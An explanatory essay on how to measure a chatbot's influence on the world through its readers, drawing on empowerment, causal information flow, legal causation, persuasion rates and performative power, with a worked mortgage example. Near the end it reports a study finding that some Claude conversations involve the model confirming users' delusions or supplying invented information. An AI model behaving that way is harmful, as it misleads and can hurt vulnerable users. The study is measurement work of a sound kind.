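# How to count an AI model's influence when it passes through human readers

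## What a reach measure is, and why a chatbot is a hard case

A reach measure is a number for how far an agent's influence extends over people, places or time. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, from a bacterium to a robot or a computer program. A chatbot is a hard case because it rarely acts on the world itself. It answers a very large number of people, and its effects come from what those people, and other software, then do. Influence that reaches the world only through what a person or another system does with an output is called mediated influence. No published measure settles how to count it for a model in everyday use, and most proposed ideas come from work on other systems.

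One motive for measuring reach comes from developmental biology, where Michael Levin wanted a way to compare cells, animals and machines as individuals. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) proposed defining each one by the region of space and time in which it can measure, model and try to affect events. He calls the edge of that region the cognitive light cone. A later paper, *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, defines the cone more briefly as the limit, in space and time, on the size of the goals an agent can represent and pursue. An axolotl regrows a lost limb until the limb is complete and then stops. No single cell has the length of a limb as its goal, so the tissue has a larger cone than its cells do. However, Levin describes the metric as semi-quantitative, and it measures goals. A chatbot could have very large effects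 without having any goal of that size, so counting its influence requires a different measure.

### Channels, bits and empowerment

The most relevant candidate is empowerment, which the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005. *Empowerment* starts from the observation that in some board games a player does well by keeping many moves available. Counting moves is too crude in general, because two different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. The paper therefore uses information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon developed for sending messages over noisy lines.

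The construction has four parts. A channel is a rule giving the probability of each outcome for each thing the agent might do, written p(s|a) for outcome s and action a. Mutual information is how many bits the outcome reveals about what the agent did, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

I(A;S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

The sum runs over all actions and outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later survey with the same short title, write the same quantity as H(S) − H(S|A): the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information the channel allows over all ways of choosing the action:

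C = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions, or a sequence of them, to later states of its world.

Suppose an agent can push a lever up, which turns a lamp on, or down, which turns it off, and it picks each position half the time. Someone who has not seen the lever has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and none once they learn the lever's position, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. No other mix of ups and downs gives more, so the capacity is 1 bit. If the wiring fails at random, so that one push in ten has the wrong result, knowing the lever's position still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, and the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. If the wire is cut, the capacity is zero. Adding a third lever position with the same effect as "up" would not change the capacity in any of these cases.

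Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, interpret empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of outcomes an agent can bring about. This is exact when every action has one certain result. Two reachable states then give 1 bit, four give 2, and about a thousand give 10, so doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit.

Two choices in the definition matter a lot for a chatbot. The first is to use a maximum, so empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. An agent that always pushes the lever up has the same empowerment as one that varies its pushes, even though the mutual information between lever and lamp is zero when the lever always goes up.

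The second choice is where the channel ends. Klyubin and colleagues ended it at the agent's own sensors, so their measure counts only influence the agent can perceive. Their example is a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Read literally, the 2005 definition would give a low score to a model that advised a million people and never learned what any of them did.

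A recent adaptation to language models changes both choices. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define influence over the underlying states of the environment instead of the agent's observations. They also replace the maximum with the agent's actual policy, the rule by which a model turns any input into a reply. Their quantity, effective empowerment, is the average information that an action carries about a later state, given the state in which the agent took it. They estimate it from transcripts. In one test, a model moved around a five-by-five grid. It scored very low when immovable boxes confined it to two squares, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes. In small games where the true value can be computed, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with it.

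Song and colleagues also found that effective empowerment correlated with task performance in games, web browsing and tool use. In these settings, the model's own moves change the state of a game, a website or a database. Applying the same quantity to a model whose outputs go to a million human readers extends their work. As with the lever that is always up, a policy that gives everyone the same answer in the same situation has zero effective empowerment, however many people follow the answer.

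### Why correlation is not enough

Mutual information is symmetric. The lamp carries as much information about the lever as the lever does about the lamp, so the number alone does not establish which one moves the other, or whether either does. Ay and Polani (2006) give an example in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. A coin toss W has two copies, X and Y, which share 1 bit, the most that two binary variables can share. If an experimenter sets X by hand, Y does not change. The causal flow from X to Y is therefore zero, and the shared bit comes entirely from the coin.

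The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a fourth variable, Z, is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 when they match. They always match, so Z is always 0 and has no correlation with the coin. But if the experimenter holds Y fixed and varies the coin, Z follows the coin exactly. This is a flow of 1 bit that passive observation could not reveal.

Another of their examples is closer to the situation of someone taking advice. In one system, Z simply copies X. In a second, Z copies X when X and Y agree and tosses a coin when they disagree. Since X and Y always agree when nobody intervenes, the two systems produce identical records. But when Y is set by intervention, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first system and only about 0.31 bits in the second. If X is a chatbot's reply and Y is everything else the reader has heard (a reading that goes beyond Ay and Polani), then conversation logs in which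 the reply and the other evidence always agree are not enough to determine how much the reply would have counted on its own.

For this reason, Salge and colleagues base empowerment on a channel in which someone intervenes on the action. Ordinary observations are enough only where one can rule out any common cause of the action and the outcome, and any influence of the outcome on the action. With chatbots, the reader is almost always a common cause. A person who already leans towards one option may word the question so that the reply favours it. The reply and the decision then match because both come from that leaning. To separate the reply's effect from the reader's leaning, one has to vary the reply, or the model, independently of who is asking, and compare the result with a baseline of what would have happened without the model or with a different one.

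Even after an intervention, people can still disagree about the size of an effect. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) lists natural requirements for a measure of causal strength and argues that several established measures, including average causal effect and information flow, fail to meet them in networks of three variables or fewer. It proposes corrupting a causal link and measuring how far the overall distribution shifts.

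### The chain from a policy to the world

For a chatbot the path of influence has five stages:

policy → reply → reader's belief → reader's act → later world

The developer fixes the policy before any conversation begins. Given a question, the policy produces a reply, usually with some randomness. The reader may or may not believe the reply. A reader who believes it may do nothing, or may try to act and fail, as when a bank turns down the application. Whatever the reader does then has further consequences. Each arrow is a noisy channel in the sense defined above.

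This raises two problems that the lever and the lamp do not. One is that a person decides in the middle of the chain. Unlike a wire, a reader can consider a signal and reject it. Ay and Polani's information flow can include everything that passes through the variables in between, but the difficulty is whether it should. Many people would say that when an adult weighs advice and acts on it, the act and its consequences are the adult's own, so a measure that attributes them all to the adviser gives the adviser too much credit.

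The other problem is that the same policy runs in every conversation the model serves, so the chain above exists in millions of copies at once. One could count these as millions of separate small influences or as a single choice of policy with one very wide effect. The answer depends in part on whether the conversations push people in the same direction. It also helps to distinguish deployment breadth, which is how many people and systems receive a model's outputs, from the per-reader effect, which is the average change in what one reader believes or does because of the model. Either can be large while the other is close to zero, and public figures cover deployment breadth far better.

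### How many people and programs receive the outputs

The most recent figures are for ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In February it had just over 900 million. More than 100 million people now pay for a subscription, roughly one weekly user in twelve.

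Message counts are older. Users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, or some 18 billion a week, according to the software vendor Elfsight, and Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports that 2.5 billion a day is still the latest official number. The present total is very probably higher, because the number of users has grown a great deal since then and individual users also write more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported in June, from a sample of individual accounts, that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

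The available comparison with the other large assistants is relative and comes from their competitor, OpenAI. In early 2026 the company reported that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined. If that is roughly right, ChatGPT's numbers give the order of magnitude for the whole field, though they leave out assistants that people use inside a search engine or a messaging service.

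It is much less clear how the outputs divide between people and software. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave a figure of more than 15 billion tokens a minute for its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' programs call its models (a token is a word or a fragment of one). 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) reports that by the end of September more than 35 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex. These figures can't be turned into shares because tokens and weekly users are different units, and the line between the two kinds of recipient is blurred anyway. A shop's customer-service chat may run on an API and still be read by a person, while an agent working for one user may produce thousands of lines that only other programs process.

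### The mortgage example

A single example, with made-up numbers, makes it easier to compare ways of counting. One million readers ask a model whether to take a mortgage with a fixed interest rate, which stays the same for an agreed period, or a variable one, which moves with the market. The baseline is that half would choose a fixed rate without the model's advice. One reader in five does what the model recommends, and the rest do what they would have done anyway. The compliance rate, written ε, is the share of a reader's behaviour that follows the model's advice, so here ε = 0.2.

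Suppose the model recommends a fixed rate in every conversation. The 200,000 readers who follow the advice all take one. Half of the other 800,000, or 400,000, also take one, as they would have without the model. The total is 600,000, so the recommendation has raised the share of fixed-rate mortgages from 50% to 60%.

The case is deliberately bare. Every reader receives the same advice, nobody passes it on to a neighbour, and lenders do not change their prices when demand shifts. Even so, there are at least four views on how much influence the model has had:

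1. Counting stops where a reader decides, because what people freely do with advice is their own act and the model's reach ends at the reply.
2. Effects add up over people, so the measure is the average change per reader taken across all readers, an approach close to performative power (the largest average change a firm can cause in a population by changing its algorithm).
3. Influence consists in distinguishable outcomes, so the measure is how many different states of the world the model could reliably bring about, which with many readers means the capacity of one channel from the policy to the behaviour of them all.
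4. The model passes on other people's influence, and the reach belongs to those who trained it, gave it its instructions or wrote the texts it learned from.

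## First view: counting stops where a reader decides

The first view has its fullest defence in legal philosophy. In *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), the Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked why people single out one event as the cause of a harm when the harm also depended on many others. English and American courts usually ask first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether some later event, such as another person's act, relieves the defendant of liability anyway. Hart and Honoré thought judges answered the second question with the same principles ordinary people use outside the law.

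*Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) finds two main principles in Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. People tend to pick as the cause either something abnormal or a free and deliberate human act. The second principle also limits how far back they trace a harm. If a second person acts freely, deliberately and with the relevant information, intending to exploit the situation that the first person created, people no longer attribute the outcome to the first person.

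Hart and Honoré's example is a forest fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to go out when B, who has no arrangement with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would call B's act the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would trace the fire back to A. Hart and Honoré held that a free act breaks the causal chain even when it was probable, so the difference does not depend on surprise.

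The break is a metaphor. Honoré later explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) that it involves no physical gap in the course of events. The forest would still be standing if A had kept the cigarette. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the same point when they summarise the general rule that people do not attribute the later events to the earlier act, even though those events would not have happened without it.

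Honoré gave two reasons for such a limit. One is that responsibility would otherwise have no end. If a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder, few people would hold the doctor responsible for the victim's death. The other is that people would, he thought, lose part of their sense of identity if they had to share every success and failure. Without a limit, a student's success in an examination would belong equally to the parent, teacher, doctor, grant-giver and girlfriend or boyfriend who made it possible.

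Both reasons apply easily to a student who revises with a chatbot, or to a borrower who asks one about mortgages. The borrower knows their own savings and plans, can consult a bank, and can ignore the reply. A borrower who checks the model's figures and finds them correct is arguably acting on the figures. If a measure credited the model with this mortgage, it would also have to credit the newspaper article, the bank's website and the friend with the same mortgage, since each was just as necessary. The total credit would then exceed the number of mortgages.

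The view has some support in criminal law. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), which the study site PastPaperHero summarises, the defendant prepared heroin and the victim injected it. The House of Lords held that the victim's choice broke the causal link. However, courts do not accept every apparent choice as free. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a man with catastrophic injuries chose euthanasia, and his choice did not automatically release the person who had injured him from responsibility for his death.

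### The same distinction in writing on AI

Several writers on AI also treat a human in the middle as important, though for different purposes. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that make a system more agentic. Three are working out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions, acting as if it had a measurable objective, and planning over long periods. The fourth is directness of impact, the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. By this measure, a program that trades shares is more agentic than one that recommends trades to a person.

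Directness describes the system, though, and does not set a boundary on its effects. Chan and colleagues also warn that many minor decisions can add up to lasting harm across a society. An indirect system could therefore have little agency in their sense and still have large effects.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define efficacy as an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment, and they grade it from E.0 to E.5. The grade depends on how much control the agent has and whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a simulated environment, such as a board game, the agent's actions stay inside the simulation. In a mediated one, it affects the outside world only through people, and in a physical one, it can act without them. An agent with intermediate control scores E.2 in a simulated environment,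 E.3 in a mediated one and E.4 in a physical one.

Acting through humans rather than physically thus lowers an agent's efficacy by one level. Only a system that can observe but change nothing scores E.0. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, at E.2 and a Waymo self-driving car at E.4. They also expect "dramatic spikes in efficacy" when developers build agents into services with hundreds of millions of users, which would make little sense if influence stopped at each user's decision. They offer the levels as rough guides that need refining, and suggest empowerment as one way to measure the control part. Measuring empowerment would again require deciding where the channel should end.

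The closest parallel to Hart and Honoré is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that "occur via the free actions of a third party". In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

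However, Askell and colleagues add that both locksmiths may have behaved wrongly. They want Claude to weigh whether it is the proximate cause of a harm, meaning its direct source, along with the harm's probability, severity and breadth and the difference Claude's action makes. They also ask the model to imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. Harm that a stranger freely chooses to do with a reply therefore still counts, but less than harm Claude does directly.

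None of these three works proposes a measure that stops counting influence at the reader. Anyone who cites them in support of such a measure is turning a difference of degree into a cut-off.

### How people judge a second person's act

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people use causal language. Critics objected that the two might have been describing only how lawyers talk. Psychologists have since tested the pair's principles by giving people short stories, changing one detail at a time and asking for ratings.

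McClure and colleagues (2007) used versions of the forest fire case in which either a person or lightning started the fire, and either a person or the wind revived the flames. Summers reports that participants gave more causal importance to a person than to the natural cause at both steps.

Later work tried to separate choice from probability, since a person with petrol might seem more likely than a breeze to burn down a forest. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the cause and blame for key events in sequences that ended badly, and varied which events were intentional. Summers cites their story about an overdose, and stories by Hilton and colleagues (2010) about a car, an avalanche and a train. In these studies, people still preferred voluntary causes to physical ones when both made the outcome equally probable.

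These results support the claim that deliberate acts have a special place in causal judgement. They are weaker evidence that such an act completely breaks the causal chain, because people can rate the second person higher without rating the first at zero. The forest fire also differs importantly from a conversation with a chatbot, because B was not acting on a recommendation from A when pouring the petrol.

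Another difficulty is that people partly judge conduct when they name a cause, as an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008) shows. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not, though both groups usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor both take pens, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant. Both had done the same thing with the same physical result, but only the professor had broken a rule. A measure of a model's influence built on such judgements would change when the rules changed, even if the model's effect on events stayed the same.

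### Advice as a separate relation

The legal rule also fits advice less well than it first appears to. Michael Moore's newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Causation in the Law* (revised 2024), lists the conditions under which a later actor breaks the causal chain in Anglo-American law. That person must act voluntarily, without coercion, and must be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and very drunk people. Most people who ask a chatbot about mortgages meet these conditions.

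The later actor must also act independently of any motive the defendant supplied and be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. A reader who takes a fixed rate because the model recommended it meets neither condition, since the model supplied part of the motive and the reader has done nothing wrong.

The condition about motive divides chatbot conversations into two groups. Someone who has decided on a burglary and asks how a lock works already has a motive and gets only the means from the model, whereas someone who asks what they ought to do is looking for a reason to act. The first view is much stronger for the would-be burglar than for the person seeking advice, although both can ignore the reply.

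Hart and Honoré recognised something like this difference. Their book treats what they called interpersonal transactions separately from the central notion of cause, which is the notion that Summers examines and the experiments test. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists advising, encouraging, deceiving and misinforming among the ways of influencing others for which the law often imposes responsibility. People would naturally say that someone who deceives another person causes that person to act. They might not say the same of someone who gives advice, but Honoré thought the relation was still similar in some respects to causing. An adviser who carelessly gives a client false information can therefore be liable for the client's loss, even though the client made the decision.

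Honoré also saw that advice is hard to count in a single case, because people usually have several reasons for a decision and it may be impossible to show that they would have decided differently without one of them. This is a problem for a court with one claimant, but less so for researchers studying a model with a million readers, who can compare the total with a baseline without knowing whose decision changed.

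### A million free choices

In the mortgage example, the advice has changed 100,000 decisions, though perhaps nobody can say which ones. Each reader was free to refuse, and a forecaster who predicted that every reader would choose a fixed rate would be wrong about two in five of them.

The total is much easier to predict. Suppose the readers decide independently, each with a 60% chance of taking a fixed rate after the advice. The expected number of fixed-rate mortgages is 600,000, and the standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation around that number, is

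√(1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 490

A forecast of 600,000 would be within about 1,000 mortgages of the actual number 95% of the time. The increase of 100,000 over the baseline is about 200 times the standard deviation. So each reader can be free while the effect on the population is large and highly predictable.

Hart and Honoré's rule already covers probable acts, so this does not refute them. In a case Honoré discusses, someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal, and a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in. Blocking the path made an injury more likely, yet people would naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by. A town counting the injuries that blocked paths lead to would still have to include this one.

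Defenders of the first view can reply that responsibility and influence are different. They can accept that the advice led to 100,000 additional fixed-rate mortgages and still deny that the model is responsible for any of them. Separating the two has plenty of precedent. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent shifts no moral responsibility away from the humans behind it. In law, employers often have to pay for harm their employees caused.

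The reply is good, but making it means accepting the point about reach. Honoré distinguished three uses of the idea of a cause: predicting what will follow from certain conditions, explaining what has happened, and attributing outcomes to agents. The rule about free acts belongs to explanation and attribution. A reach measure requires the predictive use, because it measures how the world would differ if the model had given other advice or had not been there. Hart and Honoré's rule doesn't change that difference, since it applies to outcomes that would not have happened without the first act.

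A record of a model's influence should still reflect readers' freedom to decide. An effect that passes through informed choices is easier to defend than an equally large one that depends on deception, and regulators would have good reason to treat the two differently. They could record both the size of the influence and how it came about.

Under a strict reading of the first view, the model's reach in the mortgage example is zero. The model has produced a million replies, but all 600,000 fixed-rate mortgages count as the borrowers' decisions. Its reach would also be zero if the compliance rate ε were 0 or 0.9, provided the readers still chose freely, so a model that everyone ignores gets the same result as one that nearly everyone follows.

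## Second view: effects are added up over people

The first view leaves out most of what people want to know about influence, which is how much readers' behaviour changes. The second view supplies it with a simple multiplication:

total effect = deployment breadth × per-reader effect

Advertisers and political campaigns have long reasoned this way. A leaflet that changes one vote in a thousand changes a thousand votes if a million people read it. The total can vary greatly depending on the choices made about what counts as a change, who belongs to the population and what would have happened otherwise.

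### The persuasion rate

Per-reader effects are hard to compare between studies, because messages often fail to arrive and many people would have done the thing anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, deal with both problems by using the persuasion rate. This is an estimate of the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and do not already behave as it asks:

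persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, eT and eC are the shares of those groups that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would take the action with no message.

In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, campaigners send letters urging people to vote, and turnout rises by just one percentage point. But if only 10% of the treatment group received a letter and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, meaning the letters persuaded half the people they could have persuaded. In a real case from their survey, door-to-door canvassing before a 1998 election in New Haven had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for posted cards with the same content.

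In the mortgage example, every reader receives the advice, which raises the share taking a fixed rate from 50% to 60%. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, which equals the compliance rate ε. The same persuasion rate produces a smaller total when fewer readers are left to persuade. If 95% of readers already intended to take a fixed rate, the persuasion rate would still be 20%, but the advice would change only 10,000 decisions.

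It is also risky to measure the persuasion rate in one group and multiply it by the size of another. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the true rate as the probability that someone who would not act without the message acts when they receive it. It shows that when people differ in how persuadable they are, the usual formula does not in general give this probability for any population. The published version adds that the formula often overstates the true rate.

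Jun and Lee reanalysed a study of how the arrival of Fox News on local cable networks affected Republican voting. Among people who would watch the channel only if their cable company offered it, the persuasion rate was at least 12% or at least 37%, depending on the statistical model. For the whole population, the data were compatible with any rate from 1% to 99%. Volunteers who use a chatbot because researchers asked them to may likewise differ from people who use one every day.

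### A tiny effect on a very large network

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts from friends. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. The other group changed in the opposite direction.

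The largest of these effects was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another, and the smallest was about a thousandth. Nobody could notice such a change in a friend. Kramer and colleagues argued that the effects still mattered because so many people used Facebook. At its size in early 2013, even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

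The study became notorious mainly because Facebook had not asked users for specific consent, and the journal later published an editorial expression of concern. Multiplying the effect per person by the number of users also has limits. The researchers counted words, and someone can write a gloomier post without feeling gloomier. If word counts are a poor guide to mood, adding more users doesn't make the total a better one. Even if word counts are a good guide, it isn't obvious that a hundred thousand people each writing one more sad word matters as much as a few people becoming seriously unhappy.

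### Performative power

These calculations start from something a sender actually did. A platform could also do many things it has not yet tried, and a regulator may want to know how far it could move people if it wished. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this for digital markets, where prices and market shares are often a poor guide to a firm's power. The formula for performative power selects the change of algorithm with the largest average effect:

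P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- U is the set of people who deal with the firm, |U| is their number, and the sum runs over every person u in U.
- F is the set of changes the firm could make, and f is one of them.
- z(u) is what an investigator records about person u now, such as the hours they spend watching a certain kind of video.
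- z_f(u) is what the investigator would record if the firm made change f.
- dist is a rule for how far apart two records are.
- E is the average over chance, and sup (short for supremum) selects the change with the largest result.

P is the largest effect of any possible change, so measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower limit on P. An investigator can do this without modeling the market or knowing what the firm is trying to achieve.

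Hardt and colleagues studied the measure in a simple theoretical market. A firm accepts or rejects applicants based on their records, and applicants will alter their records if acceptance is worth the effort. They make less effort when they have a good alternative, so outside options reduce the firm's power. Full personalisation gives the largest performative power possible in the model, because a firm that sets a separate rule for each applicant can get all of them to change their records as much as they are willing to, which a single rule usually cannot do.

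Competition lowers performative power. Suppose two firms offer perfectly substitutable services and applicants always choose the firm that treats them better. At equilibrium, each firm has already reduced its requirements to the lowest level at which it avoids a loss. If either firm asked for more, its applicants would go to the other and would not need to change anything about themselves, so both firms have zero performative power.

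Chatbots don't fit the conditions for this last result well. The applicants in the model know both firms' rules, but a borrower who asks one chatbot about mortgages rarely knows what another would have recommended and may be unable to tell which answer is better. Two equally good chatbots could therefore both keep considerable power over their own users. The result on personalisation applies more readily, since a chatbot can fit its reply to the question and to whatever else the user has revealed.

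Performative power is an average, so it does not rise with the number of users. A service that changes one decision among ten users scores 0.1, and so does a service that changes a hundred million decisions among a billion. Breadth enters only through the choice of population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a rule for moving from a platform's users, U′, to a larger population U that contains them, as long as the platform's treatment of one person does not affect another:

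P(U) ≥ α P(U′), where α = |U′| / |U|

If a firm has a performative power of 0.1 over a million readers, and these readers are a tenth of all borrowers, its power over all borrowers is at least 0.01. The same 100,000 people changed their decisions in both cases. Because performative power is an average, it has to be multiplied by the size of the population to measure reach.

### A field experiment on search results

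The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results and moving rivals down the page. The case depended partly on how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this in *An engine not a camera* without access to Google's algorithm.

The researchers wrote a browser extension that could alter a page of search results before it appeared. For each search, the extension randomly chose to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or hide these and swap the first two results. Eighty-five people used it for their ordinary searches between September 2023 and January 2024. They made 56,971 clicks, and the researchers analysed 45,625 of them, almost all on Google. The researchers discarded each person's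 first four days in case people behaved differently just after joining the study.

The top result received 43% of clicks in its normal position and 24% when it was one place lower, a drop of about 44%. Participants in an initial test did not appear to notice this change in position. Moving the result down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points. Shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of cases, but in those cases advertisements, a box and a lower position together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

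The 19-point drop means Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.19, since Google could make much larger changes than swapping two links. The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact figure may not hold for all users. But the Commission had found an effect of similar size in British data for a move of two places.

To estimate the effect on a rival's business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues brought in breadth. In their illustration, 80% of the referrals to a shopping site come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results. They assume that rearranging the page removes 0.8 × 66% of these clicks on average. Google could then redirect

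0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, a large share of the traffic is not enough for a high figure, and neither is a strong effect on each click. Both have to be large.

The experiment shows that outsiders can measure a company's performative power. But it is a poor guide to how many people follow a chatbot's advice, because choosing a different link is quick and free, while taking out a mortgage commits the borrower for years.

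### Moving people without moving the total

To apply performative power to the mortgage example, let z(u) be 1 if reader u takes a fixed rate and 0 if they take a variable one. Compared with a world without the model's advice, recommending a fixed rate to everyone changes 100,000 decisions, an average of 0.1 per reader. Recommending a variable rate to everyone also changes 100,000. So if the firm has to give all readers the same answer, its performative power is 0.1.

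Now suppose the model chooses its advice at random, so that half the readers are told "fixed" and half "variable". Of those told "fixed", 100,000 follow the advice, including 50,000 who would otherwise have taken a variable rate. Likewise, 100,000 of those told "variable" follow the advice, including 50,000 who would otherwise have taken a fixed rate. The model has again changed 100,000 decisions, but the number of fixed-rate mortgages is still 500,000, the same as without the model.

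Gross influence is the number of people whose decision changes, and net influence is the change in the total. They can differ even more when the model can predict which way each reader is leaning. If the 200,000 followers were evenly split and the model always recommended the opposite of each one's leaning, it would change all of their decisions and leave the total the same.

| What the model recommends | Readers who switch to fixed | Readers who switch to variable | Gross influence | Net change in fixed-rate mortgages |
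|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, to everyone | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | +100,000 |
| Fixed or variable, at random | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| The opposite of each reader's leaning | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0 |

The last row is a small example of Hardt and colleagues' result on personalisation. Performative power doubles to 0.2 once F includes policies that depend on the reader's leaning, so a figure for it means little unless we know which changes the investigator allowed.

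Gross influence is always at least as large as net influence, because it counts every person who changed, even when their changes cancel out in the net total. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues rely on this inequality when they treat the overall drop in clicks as a lower limit on performative power.

Gross influence is harder to measure. National mortgage statistics would show no effect in the second row of the table. A researcher who knew which answer each reader had received could detect the influence, since 60% of those who heard "fixed" would take a fixed rate, compared with 40% of those who heard "variable". Even this comparison misses people who react against the advice. If a recommendation moved 120,000 readers towards a fixed rate and 20,000 away from it, the comparison would show a change of 100,000, although 140,000 people had changed their decision. Jun and Lee rule out this possibility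 by assuming that a message moves beliefs in only one direction.

A lender forecasting demand needs the net figure, but a consumer regulator concerned about borrowers in unsuitable mortgages needs the gross figure. A borrower with an unsuitable mortgage is no better off because someone else made the opposite mistake.

### When a rival would have given the same answer

So far the baseline has been a world in which readers get no advice from any model. One can object that this is unrealistic. If a popular assistant closed tomorrow, most of its users would switch to another. If that assistant also recommended a fixed rate, the same people would take fixed rates, and the first assistant would seem to have had no influence.

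The objection is correct about closure, but closure is only one of the possible comparisons. Suppose two models each serve 500,000 of the readers and both recommend a fixed rate:

- If one model closes and its readers move to the other, no decisions change.
- If both models close, 100,000 decisions change.
- If one model starts to recommend a variable rate and its readers stay, the 100,000 of them who follow its advice all switch from fixed to variable.

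Performative power concerns the last case, because it measures what a firm can do by changing its algorithm. A model can therefore have a lot of power even if removing it would make no difference, as long as its readers do not compare its answers with a rival's.

The figures for closure also show that influence does not add up over models as it does over people. Each model contributes nothing when the other is there to replace it, yet together they change 100,000 decisions. Hardt and colleagues describe a related problem in markets where users are spread evenly over many firms. Each firm's performative power shrinks as the number of firms grows. But if the firms collude, their power adds up to that of a monopoly, even though an investigator who looked at them one at a time would find very little.

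Any figure for a model's reach should therefore come with its baseline. When several models give the same advice, their combined effect is also worth calculating, since otherwise each developer could truthfully report that its own model makes no difference.

### Rare events in a very large number of conversations

Multiplication matters most when the rate is very low. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that went against their values. Claude models classified the conversations. In a comparison with human raters, over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one severity level of the human ones.

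The most common severe problem Sharma and colleagues found was "reality distortion potential", which includes cases where the model confirms a user's delusion or provides invented information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Assuming 100 million conversations a day, they estimated that about 76,000 would have this problem. On the same assumption, about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

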